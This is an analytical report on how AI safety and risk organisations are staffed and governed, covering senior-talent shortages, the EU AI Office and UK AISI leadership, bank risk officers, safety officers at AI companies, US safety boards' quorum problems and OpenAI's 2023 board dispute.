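Non-profits that work on AI safety do not have to follow civil service pay scales or the EU's citizenship rule, but many also report a shortage of senior people. John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs fellowships for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They told him that plenty of talented juniors were entering the field but there were too few experienced researchers to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many people before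 the quality of supervision falls. Organisations therefore look for recruits who need hardly any supervision, which makes it harder for juniors to become senior researchers.

Managers seem to be scarce too. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, reported in 2026 on two surveys of AI safety employers, its own and a grantmaker's. Employers in both surveys had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer and chief of staff. Demand may grow, because some donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety in the coming years. One non-profit planned to double its staff of about 40 within a year.

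The evidence on leaders and founders is much weaker. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed the posts and documents she could find from about the previous three years and found no systematic data on whether the field lacks leaders. She suspected that it does, because senior people are scarce in general and she had heard of a few organisations that spent a long time searching for a leader. She found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

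Zurek also explained that a shortage could be hard to see because, when a head leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of a sense of duty. The post is then filled, but the organisation may have lost a good researcher and gained a poor manager. Leading a non-profit also carries more risk and responsibility than technical research in the field, with few extra rewards.

Employers' requirements may cause some of the shortage. Zurek heard that openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Suppose that 300 people apply to run a non-profit's operations, and that one in ten has senior management experience, one in ten knows AI safety well, and one in ten reasons about strategy in the way the employer wants. If these qualities are unrelated, the expected number of applicants with all three is 0.3, so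 the employer will usually find nobody. If it is willing to teach the new manager about AI safety, it can expect three suitable applicants.

Many employers would rather teach management than hire experienced managers. According to 80,000 Hours, they often promote junior staff who already share the organisation's way of thinking, and one expert would accept several years less management experience to get such a person. Chilean hospital heads with management training got better results, which is a reason for caution. An organisation that promotes a junior into a senior post should at least pay for training and an experienced mentor.

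Employers also use personal references to decide whom to consider. The people Teichman interviewed trusted a recommendation from a respected colleague who had worked with the candidate more than they trusted interviews, credentials or publications. This is reasonable, since the colleague has watched the candidate work for months, but employers learn nothing this way about people outside the network. A good hospital manager or charity director may never meet anyone whose recommendation counts, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that experienced professionals often lack the time for the conferences where people make such contacts. Organisations that rely on the same few referees will also share those referees' mistakes.

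A reader of Zurek's review also objected that AI safety groups may be looking in the wrong places, because environmental, labour and health movements employ tens of thousands of people with experience of building networks and organisations. Replying to an earlier, similar comment, Zurek said that such people exist but that employers have no obvious group to approach. Both could be right, because a recruiter who has never hired from those movements will not know where to start.

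Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Employers benefit if more people apply at the salaries they already offer. MATS Research trains researchers and raises money for its programmes, and 80,000 Hours advises people on changing careers. They may well be right, but they have little reason to look for signs that the shortage is mild. Their reports also overlap. Zurek warned that her review drew heavily on MATS Research and a few other frequent publishers, and that she had been in the field for only four months. Several reports of the shortage may therefore rest on far fewer independent observations.

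Non-profits could collect better data without much difficulty by recording how long each senior post stays empty, how many applicants could have done the job, and why people refuse offers. An organisation could raise the salary if most refusals were about money. If nobody suitable applied even at a much higher salary, that would be stronger evidence of a real shortage.

### What explains the gap between the two offices

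Slow hiring delayed the EU AI Office, but a lack of funded posts probably does more to keep it smaller than AISI. The Commission planned for 140 people in 2024, and about 145 worked there in August 2026. Faster hiring would have brought these staff in sooner, but a much larger office would have needed more funded posts. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people, far more than the Commission had proposed.

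The office's mandate also affects whom it hires. It has more than 100 responsibilities, and its units also promote robotics, innovation and socially useful AI. Even its enforcement work requires lawyers and paralegals as well as engineers. AISI has no law to enforce and can concentrate on research into advanced AI, so it has far more technical staff than the EU's safety unit. A researcher who wants to run experiments may therefore prefer AISI, though someone who wants the power to make a company change its model has good reason to choose the EU office.

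Hiring speed would matter more if the EU provided more money. The office grew from roughly 60 people in May 2024 to 145 in August 2026, or about three a month. At that rate it would need another year and a half to reach 200. AISI grew from almost no staff in April 2023 to around 250 in August 2025, or about nine a month. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the hiring rules, because the office could not hire for posts it did not have. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a complaint by Voss that the Commission's working methods are too slow for AI, a problem that more posts would not solve.

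Pay probably explains little of the gap at the top of the market. An engineer on $1 million a year would give up about $805,000 by moving to AISI on its maximum salary of $195,000, or about $880,000 by moving to the best-paid of the EU jobs in the 2025 adverts, at $120,000. Anyone willing to accept the first loss might well accept the second. The difference between the two salaries matters more to a young researcher without a $1 million offer.

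A lack of money for more staff cannot explain why the two senior posts stayed empty, because the Commission had created both when the office opened. Even the poorly funded US AI Safety Institute hired Paul Christiano in its first months. The EU had dozens of applicants for its adviser post, although it is unclear how many were suitable or whether any turned the post down. The most likely causes are the internal search, the narrow eligibility rules and the slow procedure, all of which would have cost little to change. If the Commission had opened the search to outsiders in June 2024, it could have received their applications about five months earlier.

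## How the top job is defined and divided

Before a government can hire the head of a risk organisation, it has to decide whether to appoint one head or two, whom the head answers to, whether the head can hold a second post, and how long the appointment should last. Almost all the systematic evidence on these choices comes from companies and banks. Bank studies provide a fairly good case for having whoever is responsible for risk report directly to the board. The case for two equal heads is weaker, and it depends on agreeing in advance who decides when they disagree.

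### One head or two

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a Director and a Chief Research Officer to share responsibility for the organisation as "equal co-leaders". The table compares the two adverts, which came out at the same time.

| | Director | Chief Research Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Leads on | Policy, national security, operations | Scientific direction, technical capability, research impact |
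| Main requirement | Has led a complex, high-profile organisation | Has done a significant body of original research on frontier AI |
| Salary | £100,000 to £162,500 | £230,000 to £240,000 |
| Expected minimum term | 3 years | 1 year |

With this design, AISI does not have to find a leading AI researcher who is also good at dealing with ministers and intelligence agencies. Such people are rare, and a researcher who spends the week on budgets and security clearances has little time for research.

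The jobs of Director and Chief Research Officer overlap a good deal. Both advise ministers and deal with AI companies and foreign governments. Suppose a test shows that a new model gives useful help with a biological weapon. The Chief Research Officer wants to publish a summary so that other scientists can check the method. The Director thinks publication would help attackers and annoy the company. Publication affects both research impact and national security, so each could reasonably claim the decision.

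Neither advert explains how they would settle such a dispute. It would probably go to Oliver Ilott, AISI's first director, who was the director general in charge of both appointments. Ilott knows the institute well, but sending disputes to him lets the parent department decide the questions where AISI's independence matters most. It is also unclear whether that arrangement will last. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* described the department as scrapped in August 2026, though AISI's website still named it as the parent in November.

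A written rule would help, and the best rule depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose that each head, working alone, would spot 80% of unsound reports but would also wrongly object to 10% of sound ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, the possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Unsound reports stopped | Sound reports held up |
|---|---|---|
| One head decides | 80% | 10% |
| Either head can stop a report | 96% | 19% |
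| Both heads must object | 64% | 1% |

Letting either head stop a report makes sense when publication could help someone build a weapon. For routine research it would nearly double the delays, so one head should decide alone. In practice, the two rules would differ less than the table shows, because two people who read the same drafts and talk every day tend to miss the same things.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) may never have tried the arrangement it advertised. In August 2026 it named Henry de Zoete, a former prime ministerial adviser who had helped to set it up, as Director, and Nate Burnikell as Chief Strategy Officer, a post that neither June advert had mentioned. In November AISI listed no Chief Research Officer among its leaders, but it did list two research directors, Chris Summerfield, who runs a laboratory at Oxford, and Pawan Mudigonda, who came from Google DeepMind. In October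 it had been inviting people to express interest in a research director's job. It may still have been looking for a Chief Research Officer, or it may have shared the work among several people.

De Zoete and Burnikell seem to act as a pair. AISI called them "AISI's Directors" on its website when it published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), although the wording could be loose. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, Burnikell set research strategy and led the technical teams as deputy director of AISI's research unit. But he made his career in the civil service, and the June advert was for someone with an established record of original research. If the November list was complete, no scientist at AISI had the same rank as the Director.

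### Firms with two chief executives

In *Who's in charge here?*, Krause, Priem and Love (2015) studied 71 pairs of chief executives who shared the top job at publicly traded American companies. Such pairs have equal titles but often unequal power. The researchers measured the gap by comparing the two executives' salaries, years at the firm and shareholdings, and whether either chaired the board.

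Companies performed better as the gap in power between their two leaders grew, but performance fell again when the gap became very large. strategy+business' *Who's the Boss?* reported that firms with evenly matched pairs later earned a slightly negative return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' money). Estimated return on equity peaked at 243% over ten years and was lower, at 209%, when the gap was wider still. These figures are suspiciously large, and return on equity can become enormous when a firm has very little equity, so the overall pattern is more useful than the exact percentages.

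The study compared pairs only with other pairs, so it cannot show whether either kind does better than a single chief executive. The gap in power also may not have caused the results, since a company that is already doing well may let a successful founder keep most of the shares and the chair while a trusted deputy takes the second title.

Rivalry may be one reason equal pairs do badly. *Why having co-CEOs is a bad idea* (Vozza, 2017) describes a study in which leaders who had to share the spotlight often became paranoid. Staff turnover and worse results often followed.

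Other studies are kinder to joint leadership. Hübner and Gausling, in *A Reconsideration of Corporate Monarchy*, reviewed four of them, including the one by Krause and colleagues. The other three found the following:

- Dennis, Ramsey and Turner (2009) looked at 68 firms and found few clear patterns. Share prices rose slightly when a firm announced a second chief executive.
- Arena, Ferris and Unlu (2011) looked at 111 firms. The joint arrangements lasted about 4.5 years on average, roughly as long as a single chief executive does, and the two people usually had different training or duties. Firms with two chiefs also tended to have fewer independent directors, which suggests that the pair partly took over the board's job of keeping watch.
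- Hasija and colleagues (2017) compared 55 firms that had two chiefs with 55 similar firms that had one. The firms with two scored better on social performance, a rating that covers matters such as the environment, employees and human rights.

Hübner and Gausling, who openly advocate sharing power, concluded that firms should do it more often. Their main criticism of the study by Krause and colleagues is that it relies on an old definition of power. They are right that the evidence is narrow, since all four studies covered American public companies and none covered charities or small businesses. The last of the four matters most for risk organisations because it measured something other than profit, but responsible firms may just be more willing to share the top job.

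By Krause and colleagues' measures, AISI's planned pair was less equal than their titles suggested. The Chief Research Officer would have earned between 1.4 and 2.4 times as much as the Director. In government, this gap mostly reflects what AI companies pay researchers, though in a company it would suggest that the researcher was in charge. The Director might well have had more influence through ministers and the intelligence agencies. A pair like this could easily disagree about which of them was senior.

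Having two heads is worth trying when the organisation needs two kinds of expertise that one person rarely has, and when each head has a separate list of decisions to make alone. A government should not appoint two heads only because it cannot choose between two good candidates.

### Whom a risk officer answers to

Banks have long employed chief risk officers, who estimate how much the bank could lose and try to stop traders and lenders from exceeding agreed limits. The job is hard to do well because refusing a profitable deal costs the bank money today, while the loss it was meant to prevent might never have happened. A chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a reason to overrule the risk officer or soften the warning before the board hears it.

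Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured how much standing these officers had in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), a study of large American bank holding companies. They combined several facts about each bank into one index:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, and whether that person was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
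- how experienced the board's risk committee was, and how often it met

Pay is a rough sign of rank. A risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive is harder to ignore than one who earns a tenth as much.

Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares and profits held up better. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli defined as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about a dozen). Higher scores were also associated with lower tail risk from 1995 to 2010.

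Their index covers an officer's rank and the strength of the risk committee. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid examined a separate matter, who the officer reports to, in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and a better return on equity in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Most of the usual signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were not linked to better performance, and some were linked to worse performance.

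Cautious banks may have chosen strong risk officers, and their caution may have protected them. Suppose that 20 of 100 cautious banks and 60 of 100 bold banks suffer heavy losses in a crisis. Risk officers make no difference to these losses, but 80 of the cautious banks and only 20 of the bold ones appoint a strong one. Heavy losses will then hit 28% of the banks with strong officers, compared with 52% of the others. A researcher who did not know which banks were cautious would conclude that strong officers nearly halve the risk.

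Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by comparing each bank with itself as its score changed, which removes the effect of any caution that stays constant. This does not help if growing caution leads a bank to promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest loans in the same year. Strong officers could also look less useful than they are, because banks that take large risks may need them most, or regulators may force those banks to appoint them.

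Together, the two studies make it more likely than not that a risk officer's standing and reporting line matter, though how much is less certain. In addition, share returns measure losses to a bank's owners, while a risk organisation exists to prevent harm to everyone else.

A government can apply the lesson with little effort by making sure that the person who understands the danger can speak directly to the people who decide, rather than through a colleague who might want to keep it quiet. Under AISI's advert, the Chief Research Officer was to advise ministers and the national security community directly, so ministers could still hear about a worrying result if the Director played it down. A research director lower down the organisation might not have this access.

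### Safety officers inside AI companies

AI companies face the same problem as banks, because delaying a model immediately costs them money. OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules about who assesses a new model's dangerous abilities and who decides whether to release it. They revise these rules often, so any description of an officer's powers applies to a particular version.

At OpenAI, the head of preparedness leads the work of testing whether models could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. But the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework* gave decision-making power to other people. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, which the chief executive or a delegate could accept or reject. The board's safety and security committee could ask for information, and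 the board could reverse the decision.

Under those rules, a head of preparedness could delay a launch by reporting that the tests were incomplete or the safeguards too weak, but could not forbid it. The board could, if it learned of the problem in time. It would therefore be very useful for the head of preparedness to report directly to the board's committee, as similar arrangements seem to have been in banks.

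Anthropic's responsible scaling officer had more formal power. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* the company adopted in October 2024, the officer and the chief executive together approved decisions to train or release models, and the officer had to tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. Read literally, the policy let either of them stop a release, like the second rule in the table of reports above.

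The officer's independence was less impressive. When Anthropic published that version, it gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Kaplan had the rank to be heard and understood the models better than almost any outsider could, but he was also one of the people responsible for making them more capable. A bank would not normally make its head of trading its chief risk officer as well. Kaplan would have scored well on the bank index because it rewards seniority, but the index was designed for officers whose main job is risk.

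An outsider judging the current rules at either company would need to know whether the officer can stop a release without the chief executive's consent, whether the officer meets the board alone, and who can dismiss the officer. An officer with none of these powers is mostly an adviser, even with a senior title.

### One person in two posts

Giving a trusted person a second job, as in Kaplan's case, is a common shortcut. The British government did this in August 2025, when it made Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, the prime minister's AI adviser. Her predecessor, Matt Clifford, had left at the end of July for personal reasons, according to Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. The government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), said she would split her time between Downing Street and AISI and report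 directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

This gave AISI excellent access. A worrying test result could reach the prime minister in one conversation, without passing through a director general and a minister's private office. Leung could also tell her colleagues which questions ministers were about to face, so they could run the right tests in time.

Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* pointed out that, with Jade Leung's second post, AISI was no longer her sole focus, at a time when its director was also changing. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) later described both posts as full-time. If she split an ordinary week equally between them, AISI had a half-time chief technology officer for about a year.

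The effect on independence is harder to judge. As adviser, Leung had to help Britain gain from AI as well as prepare for its dangers. When she left, the AI minister thanked her for an AI deal with Ukraine and for setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants companies to build data centres. An AI company might therefore have been discussing investment with the person whose institute was testing its models for flaws. This does not mean that she softened any finding, but outsiders would have struggled to tell if she had, because AISI keeps many of its results private.

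Leung stepped down as the prime minister's adviser and as AISI's chief technology officer on the same day at the end of September 2026, because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

AISI kept the prime minister's attention. On 30 November Andy Burnham quoted its letter to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In the letter, AISI warned that AI might advance faster than people can oversee and control it, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

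This is some evidence that AISI did not need a double post to be heard, but AI had also become a far more urgent subject, and AISI's new director had been a prime minister's AI adviser. De Zoete's case suggests that appointing a former adviser is a better way to get access, since such a person knows whom to call and has only one job. A government could also give AISI's head a regular meeting with the prime minister, which would continue under later directors.

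The letter is weaker evidence of independence because, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked AISI to publish it. The warning helped his case for the international agreement on AI safety he was then seeking. A letter that criticised his policy would be a much better test. If AISI had to publish its advice after a fixed delay, with only dangerous details removed, the prime minister could not choose which letters the public saw.

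Small organisations will sometimes have to give one person two jobs, because they have more duties than senior staff. This is easiest to defend when it is temporary and the two jobs have compatible aims, and hardest when one job is to promote something and the other is to find its faults.

### How long the job should last

In its advert for a Director, the AI Security Institute asked candidates to agree to stay for at least three years, though it added that this was "an expectation only" and bound neither side. The civil service uses such terms to keep senior officials in post long enough to finish what they started and to build expertise. Companies that share unreleased models also have a reason to prefer a Director they already know.

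An expectation that a director will stay for three years is a weak control if it isn't binding. Ilott left AISI's top job in 2025 after the government promoted him, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, took over as interim director. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and de Zoete replaced him, so AISI had three directors within about a year. A three-year expectation would probably not have kept Ilott in the job, because a department that wants to promote a good director can release him from it.

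There is little evidence on how long a director should serve, and the English hospital data could not show whether staying longer made chiefs more successful. Three years is less than those chiefs typically served, and a director spends the first months learning the job and loses influence in the last months.

The Chief Research Officer's expected term of one year looks too short. It probably reflects how much money a leading researcher gives up by joining the government, and some researchers who would refuse three years may agree to one. In 2026, AISI took about eleven weeks to name a Director after advertising the job. At that speed, it would have to start looking for the next Chief Research Officer after about nine months, just as the current one was settling in. If both leaders started together and each left after the minimum term, AISI would lose both at the end of the third year. A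 two-year term for the Chief Research Officer would avoid that.

A binding term might not be better, because panels often choose the wrong person, even when they use structured interviews. If neither side could end the appointment, AISI would have to keep a poor choice for three years.

Some fixed terms only set a maximum. The five-year rule for Italian welfare managers did not give them the right to serve the full five years. The director of the FBI may serve up to ten years, but the president can dismiss the director at any time. Donald Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, after less than four years in the job.

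When an organisation may have to deliver bad news, protecting its director from dismissal for doing so matters more than the length of the director's term. A government could appoint a director for three years, review the appointment after the first, and allow dismissal only for stated reasons such as misconduct or poor management. It would have to publish the reason for any dismissal, so a minister who removed a director over an unwelcome finding would at least have to explain the decision in public.

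## Boards: members, disputes and quorums

A director who reports to a minister can lose the job for delivering bad news. Some governments and companies therefore leave the most important decisions to a board of three to nine people. A board works only if its seats are filled and its members can cooperate, and each of the two American safety boards has had trouble with both. In 2023, OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and used it, but he returned within five days.

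### How a board decides

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has a typical structure. The president appoints five members, the Senate confirms them, and each serves for five years. One member is the chair, who runs the staff. The members approve investigation reports, major budget decisions and strategy, according to *FY 2026 U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Management Challenges*, a report by the Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General, which also audits CSB.

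Much of a chair's power does not depend on votes. Members can approve a report only after the staff have finished it, and the chair directs the staff. A chair can therefore delay a report for months without losing a vote.

A board also needs a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for its decisions to be valid. If a board of five has a quorum of three and decides by majority, two members can pass a decision when only three attend. Empty seats also give each remaining member more power. A member whom four colleagues could outvote on a full board can block any decision on a board of two.

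### The Chemical Safety Board

CSB's worst disputes were about how much the chair could do alone. Rafael Moure-Eraso became chair in 2010. Beth Rosenberg, another board member, resigned in 2014 and told Congress that people who disagreed with the chair or senior staff were marginalised. A report by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff that year described experienced investigators leaving and investigations taking too long. The inspector general had concluded in 2013 that CSB needed to finish its investigations sooner.

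In January 2015 only three of the board's five seats were filled, so two votes made a majority. Moure-Eraso and a new colleague, Manuel Ehrlich, outvoted the third member, Mark Griffon, and cancelled rules that had divided authority between the chair and the rest of the board. They also closed three old, unfinished investigations. Moure-Eraso resigned in March, after the inspector general found that he had used private email for official business and after members of Congress from both parties had called for him to go.

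From May 2020, Katherine Lemos was the chair and only member of CSB's board. According to Claims Journal (2020), she planned to carry on with what CSB called a "quorum of one", which would let her issue final reports. PEER's *Understaffed Chemical Safety Board Ripe for Revamp as Probes Lag* reported that CSB had more than a dozen open investigations and that staff had to take on management work. PEER, a non-profit that represents public employees, had successfully sued CSB over a separate matter, so it was not a neutral observer.

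Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson joined Lemos on the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in early 2022. By July Lemos had resigned, saying the board's recent priorities had eroded her confidence in it. Owens took over, and by the end of 2023 the CSB had cleared its backlog.

It did so with two members at first and three from February 2023, so it evidently did not need a full board. How much credit Owens deserves is less clear. He took charge soon after the board gained new members and while it was rebuilding its staff, and investigators had already done some of the work on the old cases. A better chair, more colleagues and more investigators could each explain part of the recovery.

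The third member, Catherine Sandoval, left in July 2025. Under CSB's rules, a quorum is three members unless fewer are in office, according to the summary of the inspector general's latest report in AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026). Owens and Johnson can therefore still approve reports if they agree, but a tied vote results in no action. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board again without a quorum but pledges more ‘terrific work’* had treated Sandoval's departure as the loss of a quorum.

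The inspector general also wrote that a single member could approve a budget but not investigation reports or safety recommendations. This conflicts with what Lemos planned to do in 2020. Either the rules had changed or the inspector general read them more strictly. CSB would quickly need to establish what a single member can approve if Owens or Johnson left early.

The two members have remained willing to criticise the administration publicly, calling its plan to weaken rules on preventing chemical disasters "a significant step backwards", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy*. The White House, meanwhile, was trying to close CSB and proposed no money for it for fiscal 2026, but Congress kept the agency going with $14 million. Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety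 Board’s effectiveness* reported that the White House again proposed nothing for fiscal 2027.

The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, told Bloomberg Government that it was lobbying the White House and Congress to keep the CSB because the agency's reports were useful to the industry (*Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*).

The empty seats may be a greater danger to the CSB than the budget proposals. Owens's and Johnson's terms both end in February 2027. If the Senate confirms nobody before then, the CSB could have investigators and money but no board members to approve reports.

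### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) also has five seats, and about 110 staff. Its members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The Secretary of Energy can reject its recommendations, so the board has to rely on persuasion. Nathan Anderson of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told The Spokesman-Review that the Energy Department and its contractors might take safety less seriously if the board lacked a quorum.

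The board struggled to persuade others when its members could not agree. In 2017 the chair, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed to the White House that it abolish the board. The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a non-profit that advises governments on management, reviewed DNFSB in 2018 at the agency's request, and DNFSB's inspector general also reviewed it that year. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), both reviews traced many of the agency's problems to a divisive and dysfunctional relationship among board members. The board and staff had lost confidence in each other, and outsiders doubted that DNFSB could do its job.

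NAPA recommended new members, a full board, and an executive director to run daily operations while the members dealt with strategy. DNFSB created that post but had trouble filling it. The first executive director resigned in August 2022, and the next did not start until December 2023.

At the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a staff survey score for engagement and satisfaction rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024. By then, all but one of the board members from the time of the review had left and the agency had changed its procedures, so the score doesn't show which change helped more. The board had not been full since 2017, which shows that morale can recover while seats are empty.

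In a December 2019 law, Congress barred DNFSB members from staying on after their terms ended to wait for a successor, unless their departure would leave the board without its quorum of three. DNFSB officials told GAO that the aim was to ensure turnover among members who were not cooperating.

The law worked badly once nominations slowed down. The board had no quorum from October 2023 to July 2024, and lost it again on 31 January 2025 when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired, according to DNFSB (2025). Thomas Summers became acting chair, and Patricia Lee was the only other member. When his term ended that October, he could not use the exception that let members stay to preserve a quorum, because the board no longer had one.

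GAO reported that nomination and confirmation had taken more than a year for both of them. Each term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, so Lee had lost nearly two of her five years before she was sworn in. One of the five terms ends each year, which makes the effect of such delays easy to work out:

| Time taken to replace each member | Seats empty at any time | Members left | Quorum of three? |
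|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 years | 2 | 3 | Yes, until anyone resigns |
| 3 years | 3 | 2 | No |

If members could stay for up to one extra year, a two-year delay would leave four members instead of three. Congress could get most of the old rule's benefit this way without letting a disruptive member stay indefinitely. A different weakness at CSB is that members' terms do not end in a fixed rotation, so the two who arrived together in 2022 are due to leave together.

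DNFSB kept working after it lost its quorum. Before he left, Summers delegated some powers to senior officials, including the power to require reports from the Energy Department (DNFSB, *Acting Chairman Thomas A. Summers Concludes Tenure*, 2025). Inspectors stayed at the nuclear sites. On 10 October 2025, the board sent the department a report on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025).

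The effect of a missing quorum grows with time. GAO explained that after a year DNFSB can essentially offer only non-binding advice, and officials said it would be unable to issue recommendations or hold hearings. Recommendations are not binding either, but the Secretary of Energy must answer them publicly and in writing, while a letter from staff is easier to ignore. DNFSB evidently keeps some formal powers during the first year, because it issued its most recent recommendation in January 2024, three months into the earlier gap. The second gap reached one year at the end of January 2026. DNFSB had announced no new members since Summers left, so it had probably lost those powers by then.

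It is unclear whether the state of the board has made nuclear sites less safe. Energy Department officials told GAO that it did not affect their daily dealings with DNFSB. But Lee complained to Congress about late responses and delayed access to information in the second half of 2025, according to DNFSB (2026), though she said the department had not formally refused any request. The delays might have happened under a full board too, and the department has an interest in saying that nothing has changed. DNFSB could check by comparing how quickly the department answered similar requests before and after January 2025.

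### Protection from dismissal

Many American laws try to protect board members from political pressure by letting the president remove them only for stated reasons, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The law that created CSB uses this wording. Protected members can publish findings that embarrass the government without losing their jobs. But a president who wins an election may be unable to change how an agency works, and it is hard to remove a member whose only fault is making cooperation impossible.

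In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Their dismissal letters said only that their continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). Trump did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct.

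On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him and he must be able to remove them. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from removal without cause. The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention removal, that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, and that the majority could not explain why the Federal Reserve, whose governors' protection the Court upheld the same day, should be an exception.

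The ruling directly covers only the FTC, and its effect on safety boards depends on what counts as executive power. The Court did not fully define that power, but said it includes writing rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them on the government's behalf. The Court left open the status of an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

DNFSB comes close to that description because it advises a government department and cannot fine or regulate anyone, so protection for its members might survive. The case for protecting CSB's members is weaker because, although CSB mainly investigates and recommends, it also requires companies to report accidental chemical releases, which is a rule for private parties. A president who dismissed Owens or Johnson without stating a reason would probably have a good chance of winning in court, though no court has decided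 the point.

Congress could respond with rules about how boards act. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums, or a requirement for more than a simple majority. If a board needs at least one vote from the minority party, a president cannot control it just by replacing the majority. But such rules also make it easier to stop a board from acting. If a board has five seats and a quorum of three, a president can block it by dismissing three members and not nominating replacements.

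A president can shrink a board without dismissing anyone. The Chemical Safety Board and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board shrank because members retired, resigned or reached the end of their terms and nobody replaced them. A rule for filling empty seats would have helped both boards more than protection from dismissal. Congress could let members stay for a limited time until a successor arrives. It could also let the remaining members appoint a temporary colleague for routine decisions, if the courts allowed it.

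### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023, a non-profit controlled OpenAI. The non-profit's board chose its own members, and investors could not vote directors out. The directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit humanity, which they could put ahead of profit. Few boards in the industry had as much formal freedom to act on a risk.

The board had six members. Three worked for the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the remaining members had not agreed on replacements.

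On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI billions of dollars, found out shortly before the public did. It soon offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever signed their letter. By 22 November Altman had a deal to return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replaced the other directors.

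Toner gave her reasons on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she published a paper he disliked. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

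The directors' critics had a good case too. The board gave staff and investors no examples of what Altman had done, and had no lasting successor ready. It endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some critics also pointed out that D'Angelo ran a competing chatbot service, though nobody has shown that this influenced his vote.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and concluded that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the previous directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

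OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence. The firm's conclusion is also compatible with most of Toner's account, because a board may have no objection to any particular product and still decide that it cannot oversee a chief executive whose information it does not trust.

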